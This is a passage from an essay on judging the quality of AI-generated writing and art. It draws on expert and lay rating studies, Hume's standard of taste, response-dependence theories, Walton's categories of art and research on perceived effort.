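The experts also agreed with each other more than general readers did. For writing quality, Chakrabarty and colleagues report a kappa of 0.41 among experts before fine-tuning and 0.67 after it, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 among general readers. This could be because experts see something that others can't, or because they learned the same tastes in similar classrooms. General readers, in turn, may disagree because they care about different things, not because they answer carelessly. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students chose between stories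 by two kinds of AI model. One student preferred the reasoning models' stories 80 percent of the time and another only 36.7 percent, and their choices and comments suggested that such differences were steady.

A better test would show lay readers what the experts noticed and ask them to choose again. If they changed their minds, they had probably missed something, though some might just be deferring to the experts. If they saw the point and still preferred the easier story, they would be valuing different things from the experts. None of these studies ran this test. On present evidence, both explanations seem partly right, and how much each contributes is unknown.

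### Experts' agreement as a measure of creativity

Psychologists who study creativity often define it in a way that favours experts' judgments over ordinary readers'. In the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, a work is creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree that it is. According to *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design*, her rules say that judges must have experience in the field, work separately, see the works in random order, and rate them against each other instead of against a fixed standard. The judges usually receive no definition of creativity.

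The method is attractive because researchers don't have to choose a theory of creativity first. *Anodal tDCS to Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Performance*, a study of jazz improvisers, explains that it also resembles how juries and editors make decisions. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as remarkably reliable and cites evidence that its ratings predict people's real-life creative achievements. The evidence about achievements is important because raters could also agree out of shared prejudice.

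Experts sometimes disagree with one another. For *Relationships among creativity indices*, five haiku experts rated poems by undergraduates. The intraclass correlation for their averaged ratings was below 0.20, and the researchers dropped the haiku scores from their analysis. The experts who read the *New Yorker* and AI stories had explicit tests to apply, yet *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports kappas of only 0.27 to 0.39 for their verdicts on structure, coherence, pacing and literary devices. Agreement was better when the researchers added up each expert's 14 verdicts, with a correlation of 0.69. The huge gap in quality between *The New Yorker* and the chatbots of 2023 may explain part of that, since judges easily agree about large differences.

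Judges who agree may have different reasons. Laverghetta and colleagues had 72 people with science or engineering degrees rate the originality of solutions to practical problems. Those who first saw examples with scores relied less on how far a solution was from everyday ideas. Yet both groups agreed about equally well with an earlier expert panel, with correlations of 0.47 for those who saw examples and 0.44 for those who didn't. An overall score would not have shown the difference in what they were judging.

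The technique is hard to apply to AI writing for two reasons. First, judges rate works against each other, so a GPT-4 story will get lower ratings among *New Yorker* stories than among GPT-2 stories, and researchers can't compare its scores across studies. Second, the evidence that ratings predict achievement comes from people, whose later careers researchers can follow. It doesn't show that a high rating means the same thing for a language model's story.

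### The literary scholars' objection

In *Technologies of Literature*, the literary scholars Barbour, Gelder and Sumner (2025) argue that the poetry study misunderstood what judging a poem involves. They consider its findings trivial because they show only that people who seldom read poetry prefer easy, formulaic poems to difficult ones. They also object that the study treated judgement as no more than the preferences of isolated, interchangeable individuals. They think people learn to judge literature from other readers and from institutions such as schools and criticism, and that a verdict on a poem draws on standards a community has built up, so a study of literary judgement should consider how people develop their taste.

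This is a good objection to treating the ratings as evidence of literary merit. It is weaker if the ratings are only meant to measure what occasional readers enjoy, because those readers are the right people to ask. The objection also counts against relying too heavily on experts' agreement. If taste comes from a community, the 28 writers' agreement partly reflects American creative writing programmes in the 2020s, and critics trained in another tradition might agree just as firmly on something else.

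Barbour and colleagues are less convincing when they write that machine text is still fairly easy to tell from human text. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates read poems by established poets and by a language model that had been through a long poetry workshop. They labelled 54 percent of the human poems and 52 percent of the AI poems as human.

Barbour and colleagues quote the computer scientist Ernest Davis to show how weak ChatGPT's poems were. Davis found no original or interesting thought, metaphor or phrase in any of the 50 that Porter and Machery generated. The lay readers' ratings support him a little, because originality was the only one of the fourteen qualities on which they didn't rate the AI poems detectably higher than the human ones.

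## Does quality depend on the kind of mind that perceives it?

The creative writing graduates and general readers who disagreed about the same passages had different training, but much the same senses, memory and feelings. Philosophers have long asked whether a thing would still be beautiful to a creature with different senses or a different kind of mind. If it might not be, beauty has a *perceiver-relative standard*, one that depends on the constitution of those who perceive the work. David Hume accepted something close to this view but still held that some people's standards are better than others', and philosophers still argue about whether the two positions are consistent.

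### Animals, toads and spirits

Hutcheson, in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), compares beauty to sweetness. Something in sugar acts on the tongue, but the sweetness is a sensation in the person who tastes it. In the same way, he writes, the word "beauty" "properly denotes the Perception of some Mind". He says people perceive beauty through an internal sense, which he considers separate from sight and hearing because someone can hear every note clearly and still have no ear for music.

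Hutcheson also thought that uniformity combined with variety sets off this sense in people. A row of houses that differ within a common pattern has both, while a blank wall has only uniformity and a heap of rubble only variety. He calls beauty a "compound ratio" of the two, meaning their product, so doubling a thing's variety without changing its uniformity would make it twice as beautiful. It's best not to take the arithmetic literally, since he offers no way to measure either quantity.

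He applies this formula only to what is "beautiful to Men". Nobody knows how varied the senses of animals are, so we can't say that any form in nature has no beauty. It "may still please some perceiving Power".

Hutcheson links the purpose of our sense of beauty to the fact that regular objects are easier for a limited mind to grasp and remember, because seeing one or two parts often tells us about the rest. He asks whether an all-knowing being would find any excellence in regular forms, and thinks people can hardly answer. A being that could take in a million unrelated details at a glance would at least not need regularity to help it understand them. If Hutcheson is right, our taste for order may come partly from the limits of our memory.

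In *The Philosophical Dictionary* (1764), Voltaire jokes that a toad, if asked what beauty is, would describe his toad wife, with her big round eyes and yellow belly. He also tells of a philosopher who admires a French tragedy, then travels to England and finds that a perfect translation of it makes the whole audience yawn. The philosopher concludes that beauty is often very relative.

The English audience could learn to enjoy French tragedy, but a person could not learn to see toads as a toad does. Differences of custom are therefore weak evidence about how differences of constitution would affect taste. Voltaire also makes an exception for moral beauty, because he thinks people everywhere find it beautiful when someone dies for a friend.

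In section 5 of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant holds that beauty exists only for beings that are both animal and rational, which in practice means humans. Animals without reason can find things agreeable, as a dog enjoys its dinner, and purely rational spirits, if there are any, could recognise what is good, but neither would find anything beautiful. Kant agrees with Hutcheson that beauty depends on the perceiver, but in Kant's view the toad has no standard of beauty to rival ours.

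### Hume's argument

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), begins with the case against any standard. On this view, a judgement about a fact can be wrong because it refers to something outside the mind, but a feeling, or "sentiment", refers to nothing beyond itself, so "All sentiment is right". "Beauty is no quality in things themselves", and looking for real beauty is as pointless as looking for the real sweetness or bitterness of a drink. Hume is describing other people's philosophy here, though philosophers often quote the line about beauty as his own opinion. He does later say for himself that beauty and deformity "belong entirely to the sentiment".

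He then points out that nobody lives by this philosophy. We would think it as absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby with John Milton as to call a molehill as high as the peak of Tenerife. So even if beauty is a matter of feeling, some feelings seem to deserve more weight than others. (Hume's second example is that Joseph Addison is far above John Bunyan. Many readers today would put Bunyan first, which suggests some caution about what seems absurd to a particular generation.)

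Hume explains agreement about beauty by a shared human constitution, so beauty doesn't have to be in the object. Some forms please people and others displease them "from the original structure of the internal fabric" of the mind. The rules of art are only generalisations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages, so experience can overturn them. If readers enjoy the parts of a poem that critics call faults, "they cannot be faults". His best evidence for a common constitution is that people in Paris and London still admired Homer two thousand years after he pleased people in Athens and Rome.

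People with a common constitution can still disagree, because a mind can be out of order. A man with a fever, for example, can't judge flavours well. We take an object's true colour to be the one a healthy eye sees in daylight, even if we believe that colour exists only in the mind. Likewise, if people whose faculties are sound largely agree in their feelings about a work, we can base an idea of perfect beauty on that agreement. Hume writes that "In each creature, there is a sound and a defective state". A fever is a departure from human health, so this standard lets us rank one person's taste above another's, but not a healthy person's taste against a healthy toad's.

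Sound taste is harder to maintain than sound eyesight. Hume says that a true judge needs good sense, sensitivity to small details, practice in the art, comparison with other works, and freedom from prejudice. Few people have all five. He says the standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of such judges, "wherever they are to be found".

Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The kinsmen had detected something real that the others had missed. Hume adds that they would have been just as right if nobody had emptied the cask, but the doubters would have been harder to convince.

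Hume compares the rules of art to the key on a leather thong found at the bottom of a wine cask, which proved that two tasters had been right to detect leather and iron in the wine. A critic can show a doubter a principle, illustrate it with works where the doubter feels its effect, and then show that it applies to the disputed work. If the doubter still feels nothing, Hume says, he has to admit that the fault lies in himself.

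In Hume's story, the key found in the wine shows that the wine contained iron and leather, but not that a trace of iron makes wine worse. For that, Hume relies on the further claim that people with sound palates dislike the taste. The key could show that the other drinkers had poor perception even if they all loved the taste of iron. Each kinsman also missed what the other had tasted, which may be one reason to want a joint verdict.

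A common objection is that the argument is circular, because we identify good works by asking true judges and true judges by their taste for good works. The philosopher Peter Kivy replied that this affects at most two of the five marks of a true judge. We may need to know which works are good to say whether someone has practised on them and compared them properly. But we don't need to settle what is beautiful to test whether a person notices fine differences, reasons well or has a grudge against the author.

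### How much can a judge hold in mind?

Hume says a critic needs good sense partly because the parts of the best works relate to one another, and someone "whose thought is not capacious enough to comprehend all those parts" can't perceive the beauties or faults of the whole. A playgoer who has forgotten the first act by the fifth, for example, can't tell whether the ending follows from the beginning. Elsewhere, Hume says that many works of art require a good deal of reasoning before we can feel the right sentiment (*Hume's Aesthetics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

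Capacity comes in degrees, and nothing in the essay suggests that human capacity is the greatest possible. Suppose a composer writes an hour of music whose second half is the first half played backwards. Few listeners, if any, would hear this, but a creature with a far better memory might hear it at once and delight in it. By Hume's test, this creature would be a better judge of how the parts fit together, and we could confirm that it was right by reading the score, much as emptying the cask confirmed the tasters' judgment. Hutcheson would also expect the creature to enjoy the music more, since he thinks people enjoy more complex kinds of uniformity as their capacity to retain and compare grows.

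But perceiving more of a work isn't enough to judge how good it is. Hume says we should judge every work by how well it serves its purpose. The purpose of poetry, he says, is "to please by means of the passions and the imagination". If the composer wrote for human listeners, a symmetry that none of them can hear does little to please them.

A better memory could even spoil some works. A detective novelist may plant a clue in chapter two and count on the reader to half forget it. A reader who forgot nothing might find the solution obvious and the book dull. Calling the novel a failure for that reason would be odd, since it works as its author intended for readers who do forget.

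Hume can reply that critics should adopt the point of view a work requires. Someone who reads an old speech should imagine being in the orator's audience. Kendall Walton argued much later that a critic also has to know what category a work belongs to. When a work is addressed to the public, Hume tries to forget his friendships and quarrels and respond as "a man in general". A reader with a perfect memory could similarly try to respond as a forgetful reader would, but this is harder than setting aside a quarrel. A human critic who forgets his personal circumstances still responds as a human, whereas a different kind of creature would have to imagine or predict human feelings.

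The critics Hume describes feel pleasure or displeasure themselves, and their verdict depends on that feeling. He doesn't seem to have considered a judge who predicts the feeling instead. If a prediction is enough, the judge's own constitution matters much less.

### When neither side is at fault

Near the end of the essay, Hume admits that criticism can't remove every difference in taste. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. People choose a favourite author as they choose a friend, for a similar temperament. Customs matter too, which is why comedies don't transfer easily between cultures. Where a difference in "internal frame or external situation" is "entirely blameless on both sides", he says, "we seek in vain for a standard" that could reconcile the two opinions.

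Hume treats disagreements in taste where neither side is at fault as a small exception. A man of forty who prefers Horace can still see that Ovid is a fine poet, because the general principles of taste are uniform in human nature. But if the two parties didn't share a nature, nothing in Hume's essay would keep the exception small, and they could disagree about almost everything without either being at fault. So Hume's argument, if it succeeds, supports a standard for human beings, but doesn't show that this standard is better than one suited to some other creature.

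The remark about capacity and the remark about internal frames therefore have opposite implications for a perceiver unlike us. A perceiver who can hold the parts of a work together is a better judge than one who can't. But if two perceivers have taken in the same parts and only one enjoys them, neither may be the better judge. Before ranking two perceivers, we need to know whether they differ in capacity or in internal frames.

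When two parties disagree about quality, one way to find out why is to point to what one of them may have missed. Hume says that many people who have only a faint perception of beauty on their own can enjoy a fine stroke once someone shows it to them. This test would have helped to explain why experts and ordinary readers disagree. The test fails when a perceiver can't take in the feature even with help. For example, a listener can learn from the score that the music runs backwards and still not hear it, and so can't find out whether hearing it would be a pleasure.

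Deciding which differences are blameless can also be hard, because it requires a judgement that others can dispute. Hume tells readers to forgive ancient poems in which princesses fetch water, because he considers such customs innocent. But when a poet describes cruelty without disapproval, Hume counts it as a flaw in the poem and refuses to share the feeling. A reader with different morals would probably find similar flaws in Hume's favourite works.

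The philosopher John Bender has used differences in sensitivity to argue that aesthetic properties are not the same for everyone. Suppose two wine tasters have had the same training and are equally free of prejudice. The first rates a wine's sweetness and acidity both at 5 out of 10 and calls it balanced. Acid tastes stronger to the second, who rates the sweetness 5 and the acidity 7 and calls the wine sharp. They are equally reliable at detecting an added drop of acid, so neither has missed anything.

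Neither taster is a better judge by Hume's five marks. Hume would prefer whoever could make finer distinctions, but a stronger sensation isn't necessarily more precise. If the best judges differ in this way, they may never agree on whether the wine is balanced. Someone who believes balance is a real property can reply that the wine is balanced for tasters like the first and sharp for tasters like the second. This reply treats both as facts about the wine but gives up a single standard for all tasters.

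Hume comes close to seeing the problem when he writes that a very delicate palate "may be a great inconvenience both to a man himself and to his friends". But he insists that a delicate taste for wit or beauty is always desirable. I am not sure the contrast holds, because a reader who is unusually sensitive to imagery might find a poem overpowering when most good readers find it just rich enough.

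### Do responses make things beautiful?

Modern philosophers discuss these questions under the name of *response-dependence*. King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, uses the term for theories on which an object has a property because of that property's relation to human responses. A response-dependence theory of colour, for example, would say that an apple is red because people see it as red under normal conditions. There are two main versions for beauty:

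- *Dispositional:* a thing is beautiful if it tends to please people under certain conditions, which we can describe without using any evaluative words.
- *Fittingness:* a thing is beautiful if pleasure is a fitting response to it, or in other words if it merits pleasure.

The dispositional version looks plausible if we reach it in small steps, but King thinks it goes wrong at the step from "bitter" to "delicious". A drink is bitter because it tends to taste bitter to people with healthy tongues. By the same reasoning, a dish is delicious because it tends to please them, and a painting is beautiful because it tends to please people who look at it. It would be astonishing if most people with good eyesight, in good light, were wrong about which things are red, but most people could be wrong about what is delicious or beautiful.

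To exclude their mistakes, we would have to require discernment and good judgement, which are evaluative conditions. King therefore treats an ideal-judge theory with such conditions as a kind of fittingness theory. On one reasonable reading, Hume's theory is one of these.

Scholars disagree about whether Hume held a dispositional theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt it. We can truly call a vase brittle even if it never breaks, so a dispositional theory would let us call a work beautiful before anyone had felt anything about it. Hume denies that we can infer beauty in this way.

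Flattery is also a problem for a dispositional theory based on appreciation instead of pleasure. If people tend to appreciate an artwork because it flatters them, the theory implies that the flattery makes the work better. A fittingness theory can say that the flattery leads people to appreciate the work without making their appreciation fitting. But a fittingness theory doesn't explain what makes a response fitting, and many philosophers liked response-dependence because it promised to explain value in terms of ordinary psychology.

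In the dispositional version, we can replace "people" with "toads" and get an account of beauty for toads. The fittingness version is harder to adapt to other perceivers. A good joke is still funny if a creature has no sense of humour, because that creature can't give the response the joke merits. This leaves open whether a joke could merit amusement from every creature capable of it, or only from those with minds like ours.

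Both versions also face the old question of whether appreciation is fitting because a thing is beautiful, or the thing is beautiful because appreciation is fitting. The first answer seems more natural, but response-dependence theorists need something like the second.

King also objects that a novel can be good because it gives us insight into something else, such as grief. Amusement at a joke is directed at the joke, but this insight is directed at grief, so it isn't a response to the work in the same sense. A fittingness theory also has to exclude bad reasons for admiration, such as admiring a tyrant because he will hurt you if you don't. Insight is a good reason to admire a novel, but the theory might exclude it too, because in both cases you admire something for what you will get. King concludes that response-dependence can explain at most some aesthetic values.

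The insight people get from a work varies, often because they know different things. A novel may teach a child something about grief that a widow already knows. Both can still agree that it is true, whether or not they both enjoy the prose.

Some philosophers reject response-dependence. Michael Watkins and James Shelley argued against it in 2012, though Simoniti (2017), in *Aesthetic Properties as Powers*, notes that they didn't offer a realist theory in its place. An opponent can accept that our responses help us find beautiful things but deny that they make things beautiful. Litmus paper turns red in acid, so chemists can use it to detect acids, but a liquid would be acidic even if litmus had never existed. If human pleasure works like litmus, a creature with other responses might detect beauty better or worse than we do, but the beauty itself would be the same.

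It is hard to say what this beauty is. Chemists can describe acids without mentioning litmus, but nobody has an equally convincing description of beauty that leaves out its effects on perceivers. Shelley's *Is Beauty Subjective* suggests that the better question may be how beauty can be both subjective and objective. Even the comparison with colour is open to dispute. Watkins and Shech's *The Metaphysics of Color* (2025) argues that objects have their colours regardless of how anyone experiences them, though it acknowledges that this is a minority opinion.

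### Powers and audiences

Simoniti tries to treat beauty as a property of the object while still defining it in relation to perceivers. On his view, an aesthetic property is an object's power to cause a certain experience in a certain observer. Lead is poisonous because of what it does to bodies, but being poisonous is still a property of the lead. Likewise, a polar bear cub is cute because it has the power to make people feel a rush of sympathy, and it has this power even when nobody is looking at it.

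His main evidence is that people can perceive an aesthetic property without having the experience that goes with it. He imagines the painter Robert Delaunay entering the church of Saint-Séverin in Paris and feeling exhilarated by the play of light. Delaunay returns many times to paint it, and his exhilaration comes and goes as he works, but he is still trying to capture the light's playfulness. A scholar who has seen the *Mona Lisa* too often to feel much may also discern its qualities better than an enraptured tourist.

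One could object that the scholar only infers that the painting would move a fresher viewer. Simoniti replies that experts in this position seem to see the quality more clearly than others do. He also finds it implausible that Delaunay switches from seeing to inferring whenever his excitement fades. These are thought experiments, so their weight depends on how far the reader agrees with his descriptions.

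On this theory, a critic who praises a work is claiming that it has the power to affect some audience, which need not include the critic. A critic who calls a mountain range beautiful may mean that it can move almost anyone, while one who praises a modernist painting may have in mind only viewers familiar with modernism. We can ask which audience the critic means and how strong the effect is, and then look for evidence. The charge of circularity doesn't arise, because we don't have to decide whether the critic belongs to an elite of true judges.

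Simoniti relies on a controversial theory of powers as basic features of the world, but the distinction between critic and audience doesn't seem to need it. Someone who thinks that the fragility of glass is just the way its parts are put together can still ask whom a painting would move. The distinction also fills the gap in Hume's essay. If a reader with a perfect memory could tell how a detective novel affects forgetful readers, they would be judging a power it has over those readers.

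The theory is less helpful when people disagree about which audience matters. The same play can have the power to thrill audiences in Paris and bore audiences in London, and knowing this doesn't settle whether the play is good. Flattery raises a similar problem, because a flattering work has power over its audience whether or not it is good. To judge a work's merit from its powers, we have to say which effects on which perceivers count in its favour.

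### Fixing the standard or letting it vary

If beauty depends on responses, we can treat perceivers who differ from us in two ways. We can fix the standard to human responses, so that a thing is beautiful if it would please people as they are now, in good conditions. Or we can let the standard vary, so that a thing is beautiful only for a particular type of perceiver.

*Color, Relativism, and Realism* defends the second option for colour, on the grounds that some animals plausibly see colours differently from us. In its preferred version, a thing is red for a type of perceiver if and only if it standardly looks red to normal perceivers of that type. A definition of beauty can have the same structure, but replacing "red" with "beautiful" isn't quite enough, because normal people make mistakes about beauty.

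| Case | Standard fixed to actual human responses | Standard that varies with the perceiver |
|---|---|---|
| A toad admires his wife | He is pleased, but his pleasure doesn't make her beautiful | She is beautiful for toads |
| A drug permanently changes what all people enjoy | The same things are beautiful as before, and people now misjudge them | Different things are beautiful for people as they have become |
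| A man with a fever finds a good wine foul | He misjudges the wine | He misjudges the wine by the standard of healthy people |

The fixed standard keeps our judgements steady, and it fits the thought that a drug could ruin our taste without making the paintings any worse. But it doesn't give human responses any special authority. A toad philosopher could fix the word "beautiful" to the responses of toads in the same way. He and Hume would then be using the same word for different properties, so neither would have refuted the other.

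The varying standard makes this relativity explicit. The drawback is that a human and a toad who seem to disagree about beauty may both be right, so they aren't contradicting each other.

The varying standard also needs a rule for sorting perceivers into types. Hume treats human beings in general as one type. Matthen, in *New Prospects for Aesthetic Hedonism*, uses smaller groups. He derives a work's value from the responses of its intended audience, and argues that two very similar objects can differ in value for audiences from different cultures. Bender's tasters suggest groups that cut across cultures. If each person were a separate type, we would be close to the philosophy Hume set out to resist. A person could still judge wrongly when feverish or distracted, but no one else's taste could correct theirs.

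How finely to divide perceivers into groups probably depends on the purpose. Someone choosing wine for a large wedding needs to know what most guests like, while someone choosing a bottle for a friend needs to know only what that friend likes. Neither needs to work out what beauty or deliciousness is in itself.

### Does it follow that no standard is better?

We can now examine the argument that tempts people from the first claim to the second:

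1. Whether a work has value depends on the responses of perceivers.
2. Therefore, no perceiver's standard is better than any other's.

Even if quality depends on the kind of mind that perceives it, some judges can be better than others. A chair's comfort depends on the bodies of the people who sit in it, but some people still judge chairs better than others. A man whose back is numb after an operation is a poor judge. A furniture tester who notices slight pressure at once may know better than a customer how the customer will feel after four hours.

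The argument also needs the premise that no perceiver's responses deserve more weight than another's. Hume denies this for human beings. He thinks a person's response deserves less weight if they are feverish, inattentive, inexperienced or prejudiced. Someone could dispute his list, but to reach the argument's conclusion they would have to show that no such list could be right.

The premise is more plausible when perceivers differ in kind. A horse would find none of our chairs comfortable, and it would be silly to call the horse mistaken or to judge its comfort by what suits human backs. If health is always the health of some kind of creature, no creature's health can serve as a neutral standard.

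Even then, the premise applies only where both perceivers have taken in what matters about the work. A toad at a tragedy can't follow the plot, so its indifference isn't a rival opinion of the play. Other questions have answers that don't depend on the perceiver's feelings, such as whether there is a key in the cask, whether the second half of the music reverses the first, or whether what a novel suggests about grief is true. On these, one perceiver can be right and another wrong, however different their minds are.

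Even if each kind of creature has its own standard of quality, it may not be the best judge of that standard. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that bees can see and people can't. An entomologist with the right camera can learn which markings attract bees, and may predict a healthy bee's choices better than a sick bee's behaviour would. She can do this without seeing the markings as a bee does or liking them, but she has to keep checking her predictions against what healthy bees do.

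## Should AI works be judged by categories made for human works?

A parent who calls a five-year-old's drawing wonderful is judging it as a child's work, and the same drawing by an adult would get less praise. The parent is applying a *maker-relative standard*, which takes account of who or what made the work, how, and under what limits. It differs from the perceiver-relative standards that interested Hume, which depend on who is looking.

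A judgement can depend on the perceiver without depending on the maker, or the reverse. How easy a recipe is to follow depends on the cooks who read it, not on who wrote it. Rowing alone across the Atlantic is an achievement because of what the rower had to overcome, whether or not anyone enjoyed watching.

### Walton's guernicas

In *Categories of Art* (1970), the philosopher Kendall Walton argued that whether a picture is lively or serene depends on the kind of picture it is as well as how it looks, and that facts about its origin help determine its kind.

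*Artworks or Aesthetic Objects?* (Savčić, 2025) describes three kinds of feature a work can have relative to a category of art. A work that lacks a *standard* feature, such as flatness in a painting, tends not to belong to the category. *Variable* features, such as a painting's particular colours and shapes, make no difference to whether it belongs. *Contra-standard* features, such as an object sticking out of the canvas, tend to exclude it. Our impression of a work depends on which features we take to be standard, variable or contra-standard. For example, we don't think the people in portraits look squashed, because we take flatness to be standard for paintings.

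Walton imagines a society that has no paintings but has an art form called guernicas. Every guernica has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but artists mould each one in a different relief. In this society the colours and shapes are standard and the relief is variable. People there would see Picasso's painting as a perfectly flat guernica. We find it dynamic and disturbing, but they might find it cold and lifeless.

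One could say that the painting is dynamic for us and lifeless for them, and that both judgements are right. Walton refuses, because he thinks this would force us to give up too much of what people ordinarily say about art. On his view, a work has the qualities it appears to have when we perceive it in the correct category. Four considerations count in favour of a category:

- The work has many features that are standard for the category.
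- The work is better, or more rewarding, when we perceive it in that category.
- The artist intended or expected people to perceive it that way.
- The artist's society recognised the category.

Picasso meant to make a painting, in a society that knew what paintings were, so the people who find it lifeless are mistaken.

Daniel Nathan objected in 1973 that we rarely need to know the artist's intentions to categorize a work. A sensitive critic could hear that Schoenberg's early twelve-tone pieces were a new kind of music, even if nobody knew what Schoenberg had in mind. Walton replied that any work also fits countless silly categories. He invented one for a piece by Stravinsky, based on the intervals at three particular points, the ratio of the longest note to the shortest, and the number of repeated pitches. We also can't just choose the category in which a work seems best, because a hackneyed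 play could then become a masterpiece in a category where its clichés weren't faults.

Nick Zangwill doubts that a work's category changes the quality itself. "Lifeless for a guernica" may work like "tall for a jockey", which changes the comparison but not the man's height. Savčić finds this counterintuitive and says Zangwill hasn't justified treating liveliness as independent of context. But the dispute makes little practical difference to ratings. Two careful raters who see the same work in different categories may score it differently. On Zangwill's view they are using different scales, and on Walton's at least one of them is seeing a quality the work doesn't have.

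### Images with no category

Ahmed Elgammal and colleagues at Rutgers University developed AICAN, an image generator trained on more than 80,000 images from five centuries of Western art, each labeled with a style such as Baroque or Impressionism. One part of the system produces images and another assesses them. Training rewards the first part for images that look like art and penalizes it for images that clearly belong to a known style. In tests, people couldn't reliably tell AICAN's images from human works shown at prestigious art festivals, and they rated AICAN's images higher on several measures. Marian Mazzone and Elgammal have argued that the images should count as art.

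Savčić disagrees, using Walton's four considerations. AICAN's images have many standard features, and viewers find them rewarding. But no artist intended them to belong to any category, and the system's training steers it away from styles that society recognises. Savčić concludes that no category is correct, so if one viewer finds an image vivid and another finds it cold, neither is wrong, just as neither would be wrong about a cloud. On this view, AICAN's images are aesthetic objects that we shouldn't classify as artworks.

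Each image belongs to some categories, such as digital art and abstract art, but Savčić argues that judging it correctly requires narrower ones. A Mondrian may seem sparse or cold to someone who sees it simply as a painting, but vivid or dense to someone who knows his *Composition* series.

This answer doesn't rule out correct judgements about AICAN's images. In Walton's main example, the broad category "painting" is enough to show that flatness isn't a fault. A critic who called an AICAN image lifeless because it had no relief would be wrong for the same reason. Finer judgements may remain open, but they do for some human works too. Giacometti's thin metal figures look frail and wiry if we see them just as sculptures, but if we see them as thin metal sculptures, we may notice the expressive positions of their limbs. Walton thought there was probably no fact about which way of seeing them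 is correct, but nobody concludes for that reason that the figures aren't artworks.

The comparison with clouds also leaves out the people involved. AICAN's developers built the system to produce art, deliberately penalised familiar styles, and presented the results as contemporary art. They didn't plan any particular image, but they expected people to see the images as art of a certain kind. Savčić could reply that a developer's expectation isn't an artist's intention. That may be right, but the expectation still makes AICAN's images different from clouds, which form without either.

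Savčić limits the argument to AICAN images that no human artist has modified. It applies less well to systems that work from requests, because someone who asks for a sonnet or a watercolour has named the category. If a model asked for a sonnet writes thirteen lines, we can call the sonnet faulty without knowing whether the model intended anything. Raters should therefore see the request as well as the output, or they may mark down a joke for being bad when the user asked for a bad one.

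Some AI works may need categories of their own. Vlaad (2026), in *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some AI images are artworks, though the popular ones are mostly bad art. Some artists write prompts that exploit a model's biases, and Vlaad thinks the results can have a distinctive aesthetic quality, "misalignment". In Walton's terms, an oddity that counts against an ordinary picture might be standard in a category of such works. This again risks excusing any failure by inventing a category for it. Considering the artist's purpose reduces this risk, since the same oddity is a mistake when a customer wants a passport photo.

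### Habits from the museum

People may also bring expectations from human art to AI works in less obvious ways. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, argue that we interpret AI outputs with habits developed in art history and art criticism. In what they call *metonymic* reading, a museum visitor sees a painting partly as a trace of the circumstances that produced it, which is why a placard gives the painter's name and dates. In *metaphoric* reading, the visitor looks for something timeless about being human. AI works tend to disappoint on both counts, because they have no single clear origin and people doubt that a machine can express anything human.

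Hullman and colleagues' main example is Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote about a text in which GPT-4, posing as him, explained why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He found the text vague and inauthentic. They see the same reaction in many other critics, and warn that if we assume from the start that AI works lack whatever we value in human ones, studying AI works can't teach us anything.

The warning is sensible, but Hofstadter's complaint was partly about accuracy. GPT-4 misstated why he had written his book, and he could fairly have made the same complaint about a human ghostwriter.

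Hullman and colleagues also point out that epic poems passed on by word of mouth had no known author. Our wish to trace a work to one person may therefore belong to a particular tradition of reading. Rewarding whatever seems most human is also a problem because, as Arielli (2021) observes in *Extended Aesthetics*, being human-like isn't an aesthetic value. A design could be beautiful and look like nothing a person would make. As early as 1966, people in an experiment found a computer's imitations of Mondrian more pleasing than his own work.

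### Effort and achievement

When a fan sent the songwriter Nick Cave a song that ChatGPT had written in his style, Cave replied, "This song sucks." He added that songs come from suffering and that algorithms don't feel. Arielli (2024), in *Effort in Aesthetic Appreciation*, uses the story to ask whether people think less of AI works because they seem too easy to make.

Beliefs about effort appear to change how people rate human work. In a 2004 experiment by Justin Kruger and colleagues, people compared two abstract paintings. The researchers told one group that the first had taken four hours and the second about a day, and told the other group the reverse. Both groups preferred the painting they thought had taken longer and put a higher price on it. Rosanna Smith and George Newman ran a similar experiment with poems, some by one person and some by groups of three. Raters liked both kinds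 equally when they knew nothing about the authors, but rated a poem higher when they heard that one person had written it. They seem to have assumed that each member of a group had put in less effort.

But more effort doesn't always bring more admiration. Renaissance writers praised *sprezzatura*, making something difficult look easy, and a performance that shows the strain can seem clumsy. Arielli distinguishes effort as labour (the time and materials spent) from effort as achievement (the skill used to overcome an obstacle). An expert may achieve more than a beginner with less labour.

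Arielli suggests that AI works have a hidden effort, spread across the engineers, the computation and all the people whose work went into the training data. The ease of the output would then be a kind of artificial sprezzatura, an apparent effortlessness that conceals the work behind it. This effort helps explain where the output came from, but the same effort lies behind every story a model writes, good or bad, so it can't be a reason to give one story more credit than another. Arielli also acknowledges that people in the past didn't coordinate their efforts to produce the particular work being judged.

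Achievement is more useful for comparing works, but it depends on what is difficult for the maker, which depends on the maker's cognitive profile. Writing a page without the letter *e* is hard for a person because so many common words contain it. It can also be hard for language models, but because they usually process text in chunks larger than single letters. When GPT-4 tried, it used the letter nine times. But models routinely write a passable sonnet in five seconds, which would be astonishing from a person.

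A rater who assumes that the same things are hard for a model as for people will give it too much credit for a sonnet and perhaps too little for a page written without the letter *e*. To rate achievement properly, raters need to know what is hard for the model, though they can check whether the page contains an *e* without knowing this.

### The same text with a different label

GPT-4's attempt at avoiding the letter comes from Haverals and Martin (2025), *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*. They took 30 passages from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They then had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in the same 30 styles. Each of 556 people read five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some saw true labels,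 and some saw swapped labels. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

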